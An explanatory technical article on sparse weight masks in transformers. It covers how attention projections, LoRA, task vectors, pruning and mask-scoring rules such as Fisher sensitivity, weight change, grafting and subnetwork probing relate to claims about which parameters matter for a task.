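# Sparse masks for locating task-relevant parameters in transformers, and which attention projections matter

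## Attention projections, fine-tuning and masks over weights

A sparse mask assigns a one or a zero to each weight of a neural network, with the ones marking a small selection. The weights are the numbers a network learns in training, and a large language model has billions of them. Researchers compute a mask for a particular task, such as telling car models apart in photographs or answering school science questions. They may then, for example, train only the selected weights, or keep only those and set the others to zero. Because a mask picks out particular places in a model, some researchers also read it as a map of where the model does the task. Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models and many image models. Reading such a map requires knowing what the different weight matrices of a transformer do.

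### The transformer block

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ was 512 in the original model. Image transformers use patches of the picture as tokens.

The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, followed by a feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their result to the vector they received. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream, and describes each layer as reading from it and writing to it. After the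 last block, one more matrix turns the final vectors into probabilities for the next token.

The original MLP has two weight matrices, an up projection that expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048 and a down projection that brings it back to 512. Between them, a function sets negative numbers to zero. Many recent models add a gate projection and multiply its output, entry by entry, by the output of the up projection. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes an open model from Meta that has all three projections.

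### One attention head

An attention layer contains several heads that run side by side. Each head uses four weight matrices: the query projection $W_Q$, the key projection $W_K$, the value projection $W_V$ and the output projection $W_O$, or Q, K, V and O for short. Let $x_i$ be the vector of token $i$, written as a row. The first three matrices turn it into three shorter vectors:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V.$$

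For each pair of tokens the head computes a score, the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, divided by the square root of their length $d_k$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

A function called softmax turns the scores of token $i$ into positive numbers that add up to one, and the head uses these to mix the value vectors before the output projection brings the mixture back to length $d$:

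$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O.$$

Token $i$ "attends to" token $j$ when $a_{ij}$ is large. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products would push softmax into a region where training barely progresses.

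An example from Elhage and colleagues shows how the role of Q and K differs from that of V and O. A name such as "Ralph" is usually a single token when a space comes before it, but at the start of a paragraph, where there is no space, it may be split into "R" and "alph". In a small one-layer model, they found heads that partly specialise in this situation. At "R", such a head attends back to an earlier "Ralph" and raises the probability that "alph" comes next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scores from "R" to the earlier tokens "Ralph", "said" and "the" are 3, 1 and 0, and ignore all other tokens. Softmax turns these into about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Q and K produce the 0.84 weight on "Ralph", while V and O make "alph" more likely whenever a token attends to "Ralph".

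### The query-key and value-output products

Putting the definitions of the queries, keys and values into the formulas gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i \, (W_Q W_K^{\top}) \, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j \, (W_V W_O).$$

The attention scores depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through their product. For given attention weights $a_{ij}$, the head's output likewise depends on $W_V$ and $W_O$ only through their product. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats these two products as the canonical description of a head. Elhage and colleagues call them the QK and OV circuits.

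Very different matrices can therefore compute the same function. For example, doubling every entry of $W_Q$ and halving every entry of $W_K$ leaves every score unchanged. More generally, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) explains that, for any invertible matrix $G$, we can replace $W_Q$ with $W_Q G^{-1}$ and $W_K$ with $W_K G^{\top}$. The product stays the same because $W_Q G^{-1} G W_K^{\top} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$. V and O can be changed in the same way. A change of weights that preserves the model's function is called a reparameterisation. Because such changes are possible, a single number in $W_Q$ has no fixed meaning apart from the $W_K$ that goes with it.

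The algebra is exact for the plain head above. Many current models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. This rotation sits between $W_Q$ and $W_K^{\top}$, so fewer choices of $G$ leave the scores unchanged, although doubling one matrix and halving the other still works. Some models also rescale queries and keys to a standard size before taking the dot product. The OLMo3 configurations listed in *ArchSpace* (2026) use both rotation and rescaling.

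Elhage and colleagues point out that if one head in their one-layer model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This is because the QK product determines how much "in" or "at" attends back to "keep", while the OV product determines how "keep" affects the next word, and that effect is the same whichever word attends. The two products are less cleanly separated in deeper models, because a later head's Q and K are applied to vectors that already contain what earlier heads added through their V and O.

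### Heads and the sizes of the matrices

The original transformer has eight heads per layer, each with queries, keys and values of length 64. Placed side by side, the eight query projections form one 512 by 512 matrix, and the same holds for K, V and O. Elhage and colleagues show that using these joined matrices gives the same result as running each head separately and adding the outputs. Implementations usually store the heads in joined form, so a figure for a layer's "Q projection" normally pools all its heads.

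Those four matrices are the same size in the original design but not in many current models. While a model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory and must reload them for every new token, which is slow. To reduce this loading, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) proposed grouped-query attention in *GQA*, where each group of query heads shares one key head and one value head. This is ordinary multi-head attention if every query head has its own group, and multi-query attention, an older scheme, if the whole layer is a single group. On the largest version of Google's text model T5 that they tested, eight groups gave an average score of 47.1, compared with 47.2 for ordinary attention, in less than a fifth of the time.

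Sharing heads shrinks K and V and leaves Q and O as they were. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026), which presents a small Spanish-language model, lists Q and O at 512 by 512 and K and V at 512 by 128. In Muse Glimmer, 32 query heads share two key heads and two value heads, and the gap is much wider:

| Weights in one block | Q | K | V | O | Each MLP matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transformer | 0.26 million | 0.26 million | 0.26 million | 0.26 million | 1.05 million (two matrices) |
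| Muse Glimmer 30B | 27.3 million | 1.7 million | 1.7 million | 27.3 million | 132.9 million (three matrices) |

In Muse Glimmer, the key projection (K) holds about a third of one per cent of the block's weights. Sharing each key head among several query heads is common but not universal. In the Qwen3.5 configurations in *ArchSpace*, four to eight query heads share each key head in the full-attention layers, while the OLMo3 models have as many key heads as query heads.

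### Fine-tuning, LoRA, task vectors and pruning

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures the model's error on some data. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases, and a training step moves every weight slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient. Pretraining does this on a very large general collection of text or images. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues training on data for a particular task. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change.

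*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a fine-tuning method that many practitioners now use. The method keeps a pretrained matrix $W_0$ fixed, adds to it the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, and trains only $B$ and $A$. For a 512 by 512 matrix, with $B$ four columns wide and $A$ four rows high, that means 4,096 trainable numbers instead of 262,144. Anyone who uses LoRA has to choose which matrices to adapt, and so has to guess which projections the task needs. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and froze the MLPs, for simplicity and to save parameters.

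Fine-tuning also yields an object that one can do arithmetic with. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined the task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained weights,

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}},$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights of a model in one long list. Task arithmetic means adding a multiple of $\tau$ to a model to give it an ability, or subtracting it to take one away. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of its output that a classifier rated toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while its perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Addition worked too. Image models that received two task vectors at once kept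 on average 98.9% of the accuracy of separate fine-tuned models.

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, usually to make the model smaller or faster. The hard part is finding weights that can be removed with little effect on performance.

### What a mask is

Take a weight matrix $W$ with twenty entries and a mask $c$ of the same shape:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & -0.2 & 0.1 & 0.4 & -0.9 \\ 0.3 & 0.5 & -0.6 & 0.0 & 0.2 \\ -0.1 & 0.8 & 0.3 & -0.4 & 0.6 \\ 0.2 & -0.3 & 0.9 & 0.1 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad c = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

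The mask selects two weights, −0.6 and 0.2, and leaves out eighteen. Its sparsity is the share of weights it leaves out, here 18/20 or 90%. Some masks are coarser, with one entry per attention head or MLP neuron.

The zeros and ones do nothing until someone decides how to use them. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, apply a mask to the training step:

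$$\theta^{(i)} = \theta^{(i-1)} - \gamma\,[\,c \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\,].$$

Here $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss, $\gamma$ sets the step size, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. With the mask above, the weights −0.6 and 0.2 can change, while the other eighteen keep their pretrained values. Pruning with the same mask would instead multiply $W$ itself by $c$, setting those eighteen weights to zero.

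A mask over a whole model at 90% sparsity need not select a tenth of every matrix. It might select 40% of Q and none of V, and this unevenness is why people use such masks to locate task-relevant parameters. Given the matrix sizes in the table above, a mask that picked one weight in ten from Muse Glimmer at random would select about 2.7 million weights in each Q matrix, 170,000 in each K and 13 million in each MLP matrix. Raw counts would make K look unimportant even though the selection was random, so it is safer to compare the share selected within each matrix, as Iurada and colleagues do.

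An older use of the word "mask" in work on transformers is the attention mask, which determines which tokens may attend to which. Vaswani and colleagues used one to stop tokens from attending to later tokens by setting the forbidden scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into zeros. This mask has one entry per pair of tokens, so its size depends on the length of the text (four-by-four for four tokens), and it selects no weights. The weight masks discussed here have one entry per weight and stay the same whatever text the model receives.

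Researchers have used masks over weights to make claims about how transformers are organised. Iurada and colleagues, for example, report that Q and K matter more than V for task arithmetic. Such claims are based on which weights the mask selects, but the selection also depends on the rule used to score the weights. It is therefore unclear what we can learn about the model when a task's mask falls mostly on some matrices.

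## Kinds of mask and how each is calibrated

A mask marks a subset of a model's weights. To learn something about the model from it, we need to know how the researcher picked those weights and what they then did with them. These choices are largely independent, since a researcher can use a sensitivity ranking, for example, to pick weights for either pruning or fine-tuning.

### Update, restore and pruning masks

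In a hypothetical example, four weights A, B, C and D have pretrained values 2.0, 0.1, 1.0 and 0.5. Full fine-tuning changes them by 0, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.4, to 2.0, 0.4, 1.05 and 0.9. The mask $c = (0, 1, 0, 1)$ selects B and D.

An update mask acts during training. After $T$ steps of plain gradient descent with step size $\gamma$, the weights are

$$\theta_{\text{update}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} - c \odot \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(i-1)}).$$

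A and C stay at 2.0 and 1.0. B and D change, but they may not end at 0.4 and 0.9, because C no longer changes with them, which makes the gradients differ from those in full fine-tuning. A researcher can use an update mask to test whether training only the selected weights is enough to learn the task.

A restore mask acts after full fine-tuning and involves no further training of the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{restore}} = c \odot \theta_{\text{ft}} + (1 - c) \odot \theta_{\text{pre}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + c \odot \tau.$$

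The result in the example is (2.0, 0.4, 1.0, 0.9). This tests whether the fine-tuning changes in the selected places are enough to reproduce the fine-tuned model's performance.

A pruning mask multiplies the weights themselves, $\theta_{\text{prune}} = c \odot \theta$. Applied to the pretrained weights, it gives (0, 0.1, 0, 0.5). This tests whether the selected weights can do the task when all the others are zero.

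The same selection can pass one of these tests and fail another. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues showed this with the biases of RoBERTa-base in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023). Biases are the constants a layer adds after multiplying by its weight matrix, and they make up about 0.1% of the model. Training only the biases gave 92.4% accuracy on a sentiment task, against 92.3% for full fine-tuning. But when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model, then kept the new biases and reset every other parameter to its pretrained value, the model did poorly. So ordinary fine-tuning does not store the task in the biases, even though training them alone is enough to learn it.

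Pruning is a much harsher test than restoring. Panigrahi and colleagues found restore masks of about 0.01% of the weights that recovered most of the fine-tuned performance, while pruning masks that kept as much as 90% of the weights failed without retraining. This makes sense because a restore mask leaves the model's general command of language in place and only has to cover what fine-tuning added, whereas a pruning mask has to cover everything the task relies on.

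### From a data sample to a mask

Calibration usually begins with a sample of data from the task. The researcher runs the model on the sample, gives every weight a score $s_j$, sorts the scores and picks a threshold $t$ that yields the desired sparsity. If high scores count as important, the mask is

$$c_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_j \ge t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For a model with 330 million weights and a sparsity of 99.5%, $t$ is the 1,650,000th-highest score. Some methods reverse the inequality and select the weights with the lowest scores, as Iurada and colleagues do with sensitivity. Some papers use "sparsity" to mean the share of weights selected, so their "0.5% sparsity" is 99.5% sparsity as defined here.

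A mask can be calibrated on a small sample of the training data. Panda, Isik and colleagues (2024), in *Lottery Ticket Adaptation*, calibrated update masks at 90% sparsity for the language model Mistral-7B and measured how well the fine-tuned model followed instructions. Compared with a mask calibrated on the full training set, a mask calibrated on 10% of the data lost 4.2% of the performance, and one calibrated on 1% lost 10%. A random mask lost only 20%. Since training a random tenth of the weights keeps 80% of the performance, successful fine-tuning under a mask is weak evidence that the mask has found parameters especially relevant to the task.

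Calibration can also take several rounds, each narrowing the selection. Panda and colleagues found this helped at high sparsity. On instruction following, a 90% sparse mask matched full fine-tuning's score of 19.0, but going straight to 99% lowered the score to 13.1. Training under the 90% mask first, then using the changes from that run to choose the final 1% of parameters, gave 17.4.

Iurada and colleagues use several rounds for a different reason: gradients from a small sample are noisy. They shrink the selection by the same factor each time. With four rounds and a target of one weight in ten, the selected share falls to about 56%, 32%, 18% and 10%. In each new round, they compute the scores with the weights already ruled out multiplied by a small positive number, because setting them to zero could wipe out a whole layer and stop useful gradients from passing through it. On the largest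 vision model they tried, calibration took only 63 seconds, compared with 656 seconds for the fine-tuning that followed.

### Scoring by sensitivity

Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021), in *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, introduced the sensitivity score that several later update masks build on. They wanted to reduce storage and communication by changing only a few weights during fine-tuning and storing or sending only those. To choose the weights, they asked how much a small change $\delta$ in the weights alters the model's output.

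Let $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ for input $x$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and it is zero when they agree. For a small change,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta+\delta}(y \mid x)\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} F \delta,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. It has one row and one column per weight, which for a model of 330 million weights means about $10^{17}$ entries. Practitioners therefore keep only the diagonal, which has one number per weight, and estimate it from $N$ examples:

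$$F_{jj} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(y \mid x_i)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x_i)}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2\right].$$

$F_{jj}$ is the squared rate at which the log-probability of an answer changes with weight $j$, averaged over the examples and over the possible answers to each, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them. Without the square, the average over the model's own answers would be exactly zero for every weight. If $F_{jj} = 4$, moving that weight alone by 0.1 shifts the output by about $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 \times 0.01 = 0.02$. If $F_{jj} = 0.01$, the same move shifts it by 0.00005. Dropping the rest of the matrix ignores how weights act together, and two weights that each have little effect alone may have a large effect when both change.

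A weight can have low Fisher information because its input is small or because the model is already sure of its answer. Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and one input $x$, and computes the probability $p$ of "yes" from $wx$ with a two-way softmax. The Fisher information of $w$ is then $p(1-p)x^2$. With $x = 2$, it equals 1 when $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.04 when $p = 0.99$.

The formula measures how easily the model's predictions change, whether or not the change would improve them, because it does not use the correct answers. Sung and colleagues also tried the empirical Fisher, which takes less compute and uses the correct answer $y_i$ in place of the average over $y$. The two performed about equally well in their experiments. For some tasks they had to add a new classification layer, and they computed the scores while this layer was still random. The weights selected by these scores were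 still useful to train.

Sung and colleagues trained the weights with the highest scores. Training 0.5% of the weights in the language model BERT-large this way matched full fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks.

### Scoring by change, magnitude and activation

Panda and colleagues' method, LoTA, scores a weight by how far it moves. They fine-tune the whole model briefly, compute

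$$s_j = |\theta^{\text{brief}}_j - \theta^{\text{pre}}_j|,$$

select the weights with the largest values, return every weight to its pretrained value, and fine-tune again with only the selected weights free to change. At 90% sparsity, Panda and colleagues roughly matched full fine-tuning on instruction following, mathematics, database queries and summarisation. "Briefly" could mean a single step or a full pass through the data. A mask from a single step was already good enough for 56.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 59.3% for a mask from a full pass and three passes of training.

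The score depends on the training algorithm as well as the model. One step of plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Panda and colleagues used RMSProp, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its gradients. A weight with small but steady gradients can therefore move as far as one with large gradients.

Pruning has its own traditional scores. The simplest is the magnitude $|\theta_j|$, which needs no data and is the same for every task. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* applies it over several rounds to weights that are added to a model for fine-tuning. Another common pruning score also takes account of the input. If weight $w_{ij}$ multiplies entry $i$ of the incoming vector, its score is

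$$s_{ij} = |w_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_i \rVert_2,$$

where $\lVert X_i \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of that entry's squares over all tokens in the sample. The reasoning is that a large weight contributes little if the number it multiplies is nearly always close to zero. Suppose that weight A (2.0) receives an input of size 0.1 and weight B (0.1) receives one of size 30. A scores 0.2 and B scores 3, the reverse of their order by magnitude.

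To compare the rules, we need squared gradients for the four weights, which stand in for the diagonal Fisher information:

| Quantity | A | B | C | D | Two weights selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained value | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Largest magnitude: A and C |
| Squared gradient | 0.01 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.02 | Highest sensitivity: B and C; lowest sensitivity: A and D |
| Change in fine-tuning | 0 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.4 | Largest change: B and D |

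All four masks have a sparsity of 50%, but each selects a different set of weights. The largest-magnitude and largest-change masks have no weights in common. D has almost no sensitivity before fine-tuning but moves the furthest, which can happen when an optimiser rescales the steps. Calling any of these masks simply "the important weights" would leave out most of what determined it.

Recent methods also combine scores. *GaLLoP*, a method for fine-tuning language models, trains the weights that have the largest gradients on the task and the smallest pretrained magnitudes. This is meant to select weights that matter for the new task but can be changed with little damage to the model's existing knowledge. In the example, B best fits these criteria.

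### Ranking within a matrix or across the model

A threshold can apply to the whole model or to each matrix separately. Suppose A and C belong to one matrix, B and D to another, and we select two weights by size of change. Ranking all four together selects B and D, both from the second matrix. Selecting one weight from each matrix gives C and D instead, although B moved six times as far as C.

Masks with a fixed quota per matrix select the same share of Q, K, V and every other matrix by construction, so they cannot show that one kind of matrix matters more than another. Showing that requires ranking parameters across matrices, which assumes that their scores are comparable from one matrix to another.

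Zhang, You and colleagues (2025), in *LoRI*, compared the options directly. Their method combines LoTA's selection rule with LoRA. In the row-vector notation used here, the product that LoRA adds to a frozen weight matrix is $AB$, where $A$ has $r$ columns and $B$ has $r$ rows. LoRI fills $A$ with random numbers and never trains it. The calibration of $B$ runs as follows:

1. Set every $B$ to zero and train all its entries on the calibration data.
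2. Collect the absolute values of the entries of every $B$, from all layers and all projections, in one list.
3. For a sparsity of 90%, set the threshold $t$ so that 90% of the list lies below it.
4. Give each $B$ a mask $M$ with a one wherever $|B_{ij}| \ge t$.
5. Set every $B$ back to zero and train again, changing only the selected entries.

Because $B$ starts at zero, an entry's size after calibration equals the distance it has moved, as in LoTA. On Llama-3-8B, the mask left 4.4 million parameters to train, compared with 84 million for ordinary LoRA. Accuracy on GSM8K was 62.7%, against 64.4% for LoRA and 58.8% for full fine-tuning.

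Zhang and colleagues then repeated the GSM8K experiment at 90% sparsity with thresholds of five different scopes, from the whole model down to the single matrix. The model-wide threshold gave the best accuracy. They attribute the worse results from per-matrix thresholds to differences in how much the task needs each matrix to change. A fixed quota for each matrix selects some entries that barely moved in calibration and leaves out some fast-moving entries in other matrices. The comparison covers one task and one model, so it does not show which scope is best in general. They also found that accuracy tended to rise with the number of calibration steps, so they used the whole training set for calibration in their main experiments.

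A LoRI mask selects entries of $B$ rather than weights of the model. Each entry of $B$ affects a whole column of $AB$. With $r = 32$ and 90% of the entries switched off at random, only about 3% of the columns ($0.9^{32}$) would stay at zero, so training a tenth of $B$ can change nearly every weight in the matrix. The mask shows which matrices received more of the trainable entries, but unlike LoTA's mask, it does not identify individual weights.

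### Restore masks: grafting and TALL-masks

Panigrahi and colleagues call their restore method grafting. They started from the weights that had moved most during fine-tuning, which gives a first mask $c_0$, and then improved this mask by gradient descent on the task loss. Since gradient descent cannot adjust a zero or a one in small steps, they let the entries take values in between:

$$c = c_0 \odot (1 - \sigma(S)) + (1 - c_0) \odot \sigma(S), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

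The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Entry $j$ keeps its value from $c_0$ when $\sigma(S_j)$ is near 0 and flips when $\sigma(S_j)$ is near 1. Panigrahi and colleagues started with every $\sigma(S_j)$ close to 0 and took only about 100 steps. The final mask therefore differed from $c_0$ in few places and remained sparse without an extra penalty.

In the larger-data setting, fewer than 8,500 weights of RoBERTa-base, about 0.01%, were enough to recover over 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on each task. Average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.3% on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3% to 80.9% on tasks that compare two sentences. On the two-sentence tasks, the grafted model gave the same answer as the fine-tuned one in 89% of cases. For GPT-2, the grafted region was about 0.05% of the weights.

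The optimisation was necessary for this result. At such high sparsity, restoring the weights that had moved most did much worse, so the size of a weight's change is a poor guide to how much that change matters by itself. The result also depended on the training algorithm. Panigrahi and colleagues had fine-tuned with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). When they used AdamW, the more common optimiser, they found no small region that worked well unless they penalised the total movement of the weights during fine-tuning. The result therefore shows that fine-tuning can store a task in very few places, but not that it usually does.

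TALL-masks, which Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, introduced, address a different situation. Someone has fine-tuned the same pretrained model on several tasks and added all the task vectors together, $\tau_{\text{MTL}} = \sum_t \tau_t$. The merged model does worse on each task than the separate models did. For each task $t$, Wang and colleagues look for a mask $m_t$ that recovers the single-task model from the sum:

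$$\hat\theta_t = \theta_{\text{pre}} + m_t \odot \tau_{\text{MTL}} \approx \theta_t.$$

Taking the total absolute difference between $\hat\theta_t$ and $\theta_t$ as the error, one can decide each weight separately. Selecting a weight leaves an error of $|\tau_{\text{MTL}} - \tau_t|$ there, and leaving it at its pretrained value gives an error of $|\tau_t|$. The best mask selects the weight when the first error is no larger than the second. Wang and colleagues add a factor $\lambda_t$ to adjust how many weights the mask selects:

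$$m_t = \mathbb{1}\{\, |\tau_t| \ge \lambda_t\, |\tau_{\text{MTL}} - \tau_t| \,\}.$$

The difference $\tau_{\text{MTL}} - \tau_t$ is the total change made by all the other tasks. With $\lambda_t = 1$, the rule selects a weight when task $t$ moved it at least as far as the others did together. Suppose task $t$ moved a weight by 0.3 and the others moved it by −0.1 in total. The combined change of 0.2 is off by 0.1 for task $t$, while the pretrained value is off by 0.3, so the mask selects the weight. If the others moved it by 0.5, the combined change of 0.8 would be off by 0.5, and it is better to leave the weight at its pretrained value.

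Wang and colleagues choose $\lambda_t$ for each task by accuracy on held-out data, so the sparsity is not set in advance. Their masks recovered more than 99% of single-task accuracy. Storing one pretrained model, one summed vector and a mask per task reduced the storage for twenty fine-tuned vision models from 57 to 8.2 gigabytes while keeping 99.7% of their performance. These masks need careful interpretation as evidence of where task-relevant parameters are, because a selected weight receives the change summed across tasks, not its value from fine-tuning on that task, and the selection for one task can change whenever another is added to the sum.

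### Learned masks

The methods above rank individual weights by scores computed in advance. Grafting instead optimizes the mask by gradient descent to find a set of weights that works well as a whole. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) presents a method of this kind, subnetwork probing, which produces pruning masks.

Cao and colleagues wanted to know whether BERT, a language model trained on general text, already encodes facts about language such as parts of speech. The usual test trains a small extra network to predict the part of speech from the model's internal vectors, but even if it succeeds, the extra network may have learned the task by itself. Cao and colleagues instead froze BERT's weights $\phi$ and looked for a subset that could do the task with the rest set to zero. They trained only the mask and a simple output layer.

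To make the mask adjustable by gradient descent, they gave each weight a number $\theta_i$ (here a setting of the mask, not a weight of the model) and drew the mask entry $Z_i$ at random from the "hard concrete" distribution:

$$U_i \sim \text{Uniform}(0, 1), \qquad S_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log \frac{U_i}{1 - U_i} + \theta_i\Big)\right),$$

$$Z_i = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\, S_i - 0.1)\big).$$

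The constant $\beta$ controls how close $S_i$ tends to be to 0 or 1. The second line stretches $S_i$ from the range $[0, 1]$ to $[-0.1, 1.1]$ and clips the result to $[0, 1]$, so $Z_i$ is often exactly 0 or 1 but can also lie in between. For example, with $\beta = 1$ and $\theta_i = 2$, a draw of $U_i = 0.5$ gives $S_i = 0.88$ and $Z_i = 0.96$, and a draw of 0.8 gives $Z_i = 1$. With the same $\beta$, $\theta_i = -3$ and $U_i = 0.5$, the stretched value is below zero, so $Z_i = 0$.

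Left alone, gradient descent would have little reason to switch weights off. Cao and colleagues therefore added a penalty, the average probability that a mask entry is not zero:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma\!\left(\theta_i - \beta \log \frac{0.1}{1.1}\right).$$

In the example, this probability is about 0.99 for $\theta_i = 2$ and 0.35 for $\theta_i = -3$. Training minimises the average task loss of the masked model plus $\lambda R(\theta)$. $\lambda$ stayed at zero for the first quarter of training, rose steadily over the next half and then remained fixed, so that the search found a working subnetwork before shrinking it.

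One entry $Z_i$ can also cover a group of weights, such as a neuron or a whole matrix. With one yes-or-no entry for each of 72 matrices, the masked model still did well at identifying parts of speech and at dependency parsing, the task of finding which words in a sentence depend on which.

A search this flexible might find a subnetwork that does the task even in a model that has learned nothing. Cao and colleagues tested this by repeating it on versions of BERT with random weights. The masks here selected neurons:

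| Task | Pretrained BERT | Random layers, trained word vectors | Entirely random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Dependency parsing | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

The large gaps for parsing and names support the claim that pretrained BERT encodes something the search did not create. The evidence is weaker for parts of speech, because many words nearly always have the same part of speech, and trained word vectors with random layers reach 87.5.

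Later studies modify this approach. *Break It Down* (2023) replaces the random draws with continuous sparsification, a deterministic method that had found sparser and more accurate subnetworks in earlier work. *The Heuristic Core* (2024) sets a target sparsity and adjusts the penalty during training to reach it. When the penalty adjusted too slowly, almost no weights were switched off until the target reached about 15%, and then the sparsity jumped past the target and performance fell sharply. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses the same distribution as Cao and colleagues and applies a threshold at the end to make every entry zero or one.

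*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) uses masks over components such as attention heads and drops the trained output layer. A mask entry of zero replaces the component's output with its output on a different, "corrupted" input, instead of setting it to zero. Entries between zero and one mix the two outputs. Setting outputs to zero suits pruning, where the aim is a smaller network. With a corrupted input, the component stays active but no longer carries the information from the original input, so the mask selects components whose response to that input matters for the task.

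## What "task-relevant" can mean

Researchers who call a weight relevant to a task may mean that the model's output is sensitive to it, that fine-tuning changed it, or that the model fails at the task without it. They may also mean that the weight is enough for the task when the others are removed or reset, or that it is a good weight to train. Each claim needs its own test, since a weight that passes one can fail all the others.

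### Five tests

Let $P(\theta)$ be a model's performance on the task with weights $\theta$, and let the mask $c$ select the weights in question.

- They are sensitive if a small change in them alters the output a lot. The Fisher information $F_{jj}$ measures this.
- They are changed if fine-tuning moved them far, so that $|\tau_j|$ is large.
- They are necessary if $P((1-c)\odot\theta)$ is far below $P(\theta)$. Removing any weights does some damage, so the drop should also exceed the drop from removing a random set of the same size.
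- They are sufficient if $P(c\odot\theta) \approx P(\theta)$. For a skill that fine-tuning added, the test is $P(\theta_{\text{pre}} + c\odot\tau) \approx P(\theta_{\text{ft}})$.
- They are a good place to train if fine-tuning only these weights works better than fine-tuning the same number of other weights.

Sensitivity and necessity can differ even in a single multiplication. A weight $w$ with input $x$ contributes $wx$ to the output. Raising the weight by 0.1 changes the output by $0.1x$, which measures sensitivity, while setting it to zero changes the output by $wx$, which measures necessity. With $w = 0.01$ and $x = 30$, raising the weight shifts the output by 3, but removing it shifts the output by only 0.3. With $w = 20$ and $x = 0.1$, the shifts are 0.01 and 2.

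A weight can also change without mattering. Many optimisers apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so even a weight whose input is always zero will change.

Suppose fine-tuning raises two weights $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 1, and the model answers correctly when $a + b > 0.5$. The change in $a$ is sufficient, because the model answers correctly with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. It is not necessary, because the model also answers correctly with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. If the condition were $ab > 0.5$, each change would be necessary but not sufficient. In the additive case, training $b$ would work well even if ordinary fine-tuning had moved only $a$. The biases of RoBERTa-base are a real example of this.

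The same distinction affects activation patching, which replaces some of a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, with activations from another run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews what patching can detect. If components work in series, like $ab$, inserting corrupted activations into a working run exposes all of them, while inserting working activations into a corrupted run exposes only the output. The reverse is true for parallel components, like $a + b$.

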